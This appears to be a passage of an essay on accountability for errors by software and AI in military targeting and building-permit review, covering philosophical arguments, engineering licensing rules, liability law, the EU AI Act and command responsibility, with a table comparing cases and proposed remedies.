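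Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they can't predict what a learning machine will do. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not determine what it attacked. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to blame. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

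Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects faster combat to end this approval. He also thinks a version of the problem can arise when a human still decides. He gives the example of a pilot who fires on an aircraft because a computer wrongly marked it as hostile, and asks whether the pilot is responsible. Patriot missile crews had faced almost the same situation four years earlier.

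Matthias's argument is limited here because most of the software in the cases described so far doesn't learn while in use. Symbium, the program used for some Californian solar permits, applies rules that people wrote, and Matthias agrees that programmers are responsible for errors in conventional programs. Language models are closer to the machines he describes because nobody can read their rules, but a city can measure how often a model misses faults before relying on it. Matthias objects, correctly, that a statistic about lifts doesn't rule out a particular error. Even so, a city that removes the reviewer knowing that its program misses 3 percent of faults has chosen to accept those misses, and one that does so without measuring the rate has chosen to take an unknown risk.

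### Someone chose to rely on the machine

Several philosophers base responsibility on the choice to deploy a weapon. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander who can't choose exactly what a weapon hits may still choose whether to send it, where, and for how long. Wood's *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that in almost every case at least one person is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* points out that the military chain of command also offers a way to divide responsibility between ranks.

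This answer is convincing when the person who chose the machine understood the risk. It is less convincing for a junior reviewer whose employer bought the software and set a quota of 60 applications a day. That reviewer had little choice but to rely on the program, so more of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set the quota. If the vendor hid bad test results from the manager, much of the responsibility belongs to the vendor. Someone is responsible in both cases, though finding out who may take an investigation.

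Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call a "blank check". This arrangement settles who must answer, but it doesn't make that person blameworthy, and the promise is easy to make if it carries no consequences. George Tenet, for example, accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure at Belgrade and remained CIA director for another five years.

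In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks that AI leaves too many responsible people, not too few. He borrows the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but he still owes the parents an explanation, because he caused a harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. If the lorry drives itself, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers and designers of the warning display may all owe the parents an explanation.

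On this view, the parents at Minab could be owed a full explanation even if no officer had committed a crime. But when a dozen people owe them that explanation, each can wait for someone else to give it.

### The nearest human and the many others

Political scientists described a similar difficulty long before learning machines. In 1980 Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. The 2021 Kabul drone strike, in which the inspector general found an "aggregate process breakdown", is a good example. Software adds programmers, data suppliers and purchasing officers to the people involved. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex the system, the harder it is to reconstruct what each of them did.

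The opposite injustice is to blame one person for everything. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Two days earlier, maintenance staff had left a valve closed that should have been open, and nothing in the control room showed this. Designers and managers had made the operators' mistakes likely.

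Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Investigators had found that the driver was looking at her phone. Elish's idea is easy to apply too broadly, because operators like this driver, who neglect a job they could have done, deserve some of the blame they get.

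A fair test of responsibility is whether the person could realistically have found the error and stopped the action. The Patriot crew had a minute to act, poor communications and training to trust the computer, so they come close to being a moral crumple zone. A Florida engineer who has time to read the plans, but swears that they comply after only glancing at a program's report, is not in that position. But if competition pushes the fee for a review down to $20, engineers who read every plan may not be able to stay in business, and the law will have turned the engineer's oath into something close to a crumple zone.

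### What an engineer's seal promises

Licensing law avoids much of this argument by attaching responsibility to a signature. American engineers may seal a design only if they were in "responsible charge" of it, which the professions' model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, adds that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them isn't enough. An engineer who lets an AI program design a beam and reviews only the finished drawing therefore doesn't meet the standard, even if the beam is sound.

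In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board applied the standard of responsible charge to an invented case. An engineer uses AI to draft a report and a set of plans for groundwater works. He checks the report carefully against professional journals but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans, which few homeowners could have spotted. The board held that the engineer had been in responsible charge of the report but not of the plans. It also held that he was wrong to put the client's private data into an open AI tool without permission, but it found no general duty to tell clients about the use of AI.

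State licensing boards mostly treat AI as another tool. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors says state law does not directly ban its use. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is stricter. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to verify the data they give the program, be able to reproduce its output without AI, and keep records of inputs, methods and checks.

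Engineers elsewhere have received similar advice with less legal force. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, passes on a national position statement that calls for independent checks of AI output, but notes that the statement is not Idaho law. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, used the right way, under proper oversight by an engineer who accepted full responsibility. *Licensure Exchange* is the newsletter of the national council of licensing boards, but the article gives Cornett's opinion, not the council's policy.

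These rules were designed for people who produce plans. A plan checker sees the drawings after somebody else has prepared them, so the checker can control only the review: which clauses it covered, what data the program used, and what it left out. North Carolina's test would work well here. A reviewer who signs for a program's verdicts should be able to work out any of them by hand, and should do so for a sample.

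Licensed people risk professional discipline. North Carolina's board can restrict an engineer's practice, require further education or order a new examination, according to *Ethics Program 2026* (2026). The board cannot impose these sanctions on an unlicensed programmer who enters the wrong minimum stair width. NSPE wants people who design or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers, which would extend responsibility to the vendor's staff.

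### Suing the authority or the software company

An injured person usually finds it harder to sue the authority that approved a building than the people who designed it. In the English case *Murphy v Brentwood*, a council sent the calculations for a house's concrete foundation to consulting engineers, who missed errors in them. The council approved the design, and the foundation later cracked. The owner sold the house for £35,000 less than it would have fetched undamaged. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that he could not recover this from the council because the loss was purely financial. The judges left open whether a council would owe damages for an injury.

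Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the city of Hialeah was not liable to apartment owners for careless inspections, so the immunity for Florida officials who accept a private review adds to protection they largely had already. California law also gives public bodies broad immunity for negligent inspections of other people's property. Canadian courts are more willing to hold cities liable. In 1984 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an award against Kamloops, which had ordered work on a house to stop because of its foundations and then failed to enforce the order.

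Immunity is defensible, since otherwise taxpayers would insure every builder's mistakes. But it weakens a city's incentive to choose good software. A city that replaces a reviewer with a program saves the salary, while residents bear most of the cost of any extra faults.

The European Union has made it easier to claim against the software company. Its new product liability directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective or caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

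Suppose a program approves an undersized balcony beam and the balcony falls on a pedestrian. The company could argue that the designer caused the accident and the program only failed to detect the error. Under the directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce the company's liability to the victim. But the pedestrian would first have to show that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that its defect was one of the causes. It is unclear how courts will apply these rules to a program that only approves or rejects designs.

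The directive covers death, injury and damage to some property. It probably wouldn't help the owner in *Murphy*, where the house lost value but no one was hurt. In the United States, courts have not agreed on whether software is a product, and a vendor's contract with a city may limit what the city can recover.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. The Act would therefore not cover software like Maven when it is used only for targeting, but it would cover a version sold to a city for civilian use.

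The EU AI Act covers building-permit software but probably doesn't class it as high-risk, the category that carries the duties on testing, logging and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as policing, education, hiring and access to public benefits. It includes safety components in the operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, but doesn't mention building permits. Its entry on public services concerns people's eligibility for assistance, so it is a poor fit for software that checks building plans. A program could also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, but a program that reads plans is not a component of the building.

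The European Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the areas the annex already lists, so the EU's legislators would probably have to amend the Act to add building control.

The Act's rule for independent human checking applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Police are likely to be among the main users, so the exception could be large.

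The Act requires two people to verify the match separately, but it doesn't require them to use separate information, so they may make the same mistake if they both look at the same poor photograph. A false match still gets more human review under this rule than an AI-approved building plan gets under any part of the Act.

### Commanders and states

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for that order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, this applies only if the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

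How much a commander must have known to be held responsible is disputed. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions refers to commanders who "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a crime was coming. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted its own similar rule to require that information putting the commander on notice was available, so failing to look for it was not enough. Under this approach, a commander whose screen shows 40 unresolved alerts about old intelligence is in more legal danger than one who never asked for such alerts. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard gives commanders a better reason to ask for them.

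The larger obstacle to holding the commander responsible is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. If staff honestly believed that a school was a base, they normally lacked the intent that the Rome Statute requires for the crime of attacking civilians, and a program can't have that intent for them. The United States and Iran are also not parties to the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court has no automatic jurisdiction over Minab.

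American military law can punish lesser faults, including negligent dereliction of duty. In 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members without bringing criminal charges and published a redacted investigation within seven months. By comparison, the Pentagon has published nothing about Minab.

Under customary law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no officer is found guilty, and whether a person or a program proposed the target. If that conduct broke international law, the state owes full reparation. This is hard to enforce because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

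Private claims over mistakes in combat can also fail. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, families sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. A US appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992, holding that the law did not allow such suits over combat. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

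### The cases compared

| Case | Who signed | Who actually checked | Who can be disciplined | Who pays | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy | Senior American officers | CIA and military staff, using linked databases | Officials; the CIA fired one and punished six | US government, voluntarily | Public testimony and statements |
| Florida bridge | Engineers at FIGG and Louis Berger | Louis Berger, but not the joints | Those engineers, by licensing boards | The firms and their insurers | Calculations, minutes, NTSB report |
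| Grenfell Tower | The council | Its surveyor, in part | Staff and professionals involved | Council and companies, by settlement | Full public inquiry |
| Patriot and Tornado | Nobody; the crew fired in self-defence | The computer, then the crew for about a minute | Crew and commanders, by the US Army | Probably Britain, through service pensions | Flight recorder, statements, public summary |
| Seattle software trial | City officials | City reviewers, before seeing the program's verdicts | City staff | Usually the designer or builder | Reviewers' corrections and the program's verdicts |
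| Bakersfield instant permit | The city, without a plan reviewer | The program, then a site inspector | The contractor, by the state | Usually the contractor or insurer | Applicant's entries and inspection result |
| Florida software review | Private engineer, under oath | The program, and perhaps the engineer | The engineer, by a licensing board | Engineer's insurer; the owner may cover the city's costs | Sworn statement, but not necessarily the software version |
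| Minab school | Officers not publicly named | Targeting staff, using outdated records | Officers, under military law | Nobody so far | Computer logs and an unpublished investigation |

Every row lists someone who can be disciplined, so software has not left any of these approvals without a responsible human. But the person who signed often had less information than the person or program that did the checking, and in the Florida software reviews the record may not be detailed enough to show what the program did.

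One way an accountability gap can arise is that the law gives the victim no claim against anyone. If a force takes every feasible precaution and still hits a school by mistake, it has broken no rule of war, and domestic courts are unlikely to hear the families. In *Murphy*, the law similarly did not recognise the owner's loss, so he had no claim against the council, and clearer records would not have helped him.

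In other cases somebody is legally responsible but nobody holds them to account. If American staff ignored warnings about old intelligence at Minab, the United States owes reparation, but no court can readily compel it to pay. A Florida engineer who certified an unsafe battery is liable, but the family may never learn that the battery is unsafe. New liability rules would do little in these cases. The families at Minab need a published investigation, and the family in Florida needs an inspector to look at the electrical panel.

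### Four proposed remedies

Naming an approver and giving them enough time and power to refuse is probably the cheapest of the usual proposals. A name without that time and power achieves little beyond settling in advance who will take the blame, and Florida already has one on every private review. Time is easy to measure, and an employer could publish how many approvals each reviewer handles and how many they refuse. It could also guarantee that a refusal holds until somebody senior overrules it in writing. The subcontractor who questioned the work on the Florida bridge the day before it fell had no such power. More refusals will cause delays, as developers in England have found.

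Logs open to outside investigators would help most where someone is answerable but would otherwise go unnoticed. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI can make military decisions easier to trace than purely human ones, because software can record what information people considered and which options they rejected. This is true of what the software displayed, but a log showing that an officer had a satellite image open for nine seconds can't show whether the officer looked at it.

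Investigators' access to logs matters as much as the logs' existence. After the Florida collapse, the NTSB could obtain the engineers' calculations and emails, and it published its findings. In the Minab case, the Pentagon holds the logs and decides when to release its report. An investigator outside the chain of command could be allowed to read the classified logs and publish a summary. The EU AI Act requires companies and users to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. That would be much too short for buildings, where a fault may stay hidden for decades. Building departments should keep the software version and its inputs for as long as they keep the plans.

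Strict liability works mainly by changing what a vendor finds worth fixing. Imagine a program that checks 100,000 plans a year, of which one in 50 has a serious fault, and misses 10 percent of those faults. It passes 200 faulty plans a year. If 1 percent of them each lead to $500,000 of harm, the yearly cost is $1 million. Under strict liability, halving the miss rate would save the vendor $500,000 a year. If victims had to prove negligence and succeeded only one time in five, the same improvement would save the vendor $100,000 a year.

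The vendor could cut its misses by flagging almost everything, because reviewers and applicants would have to deal with the false alarms. Strict liability could also drive out small companies that can't pay one large claim, which is the usual reason for adding compulsory insurance.

France has required insurance for building defects since 1978. Builders and designers are presumed liable for serious defects for ten years and must insure against them. The owner's policy pays for repairs before anyone establishes fault, and that insurer then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. French insurers often want an independent technical inspector on larger projects. An insurer, unlike a designer choosing its own reviewer, has a good reason to hire someone who will find faults, because it expects to pay for any that are missed.

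Software makes insurance harder because one wrong rule can produce many claims at once. Suppose a program passes the same fault in 500 Florida houses and each repair costs $20,000. The repairs would total $10 million, but a private engineer who reviewed all the houses might have only the legal minimum of $2 million in cover. The vendor would need its own policy, and an insurer would want to know the program's miss rate before setting a price. That would give vendors a commercial reason to let outsiders test their software.
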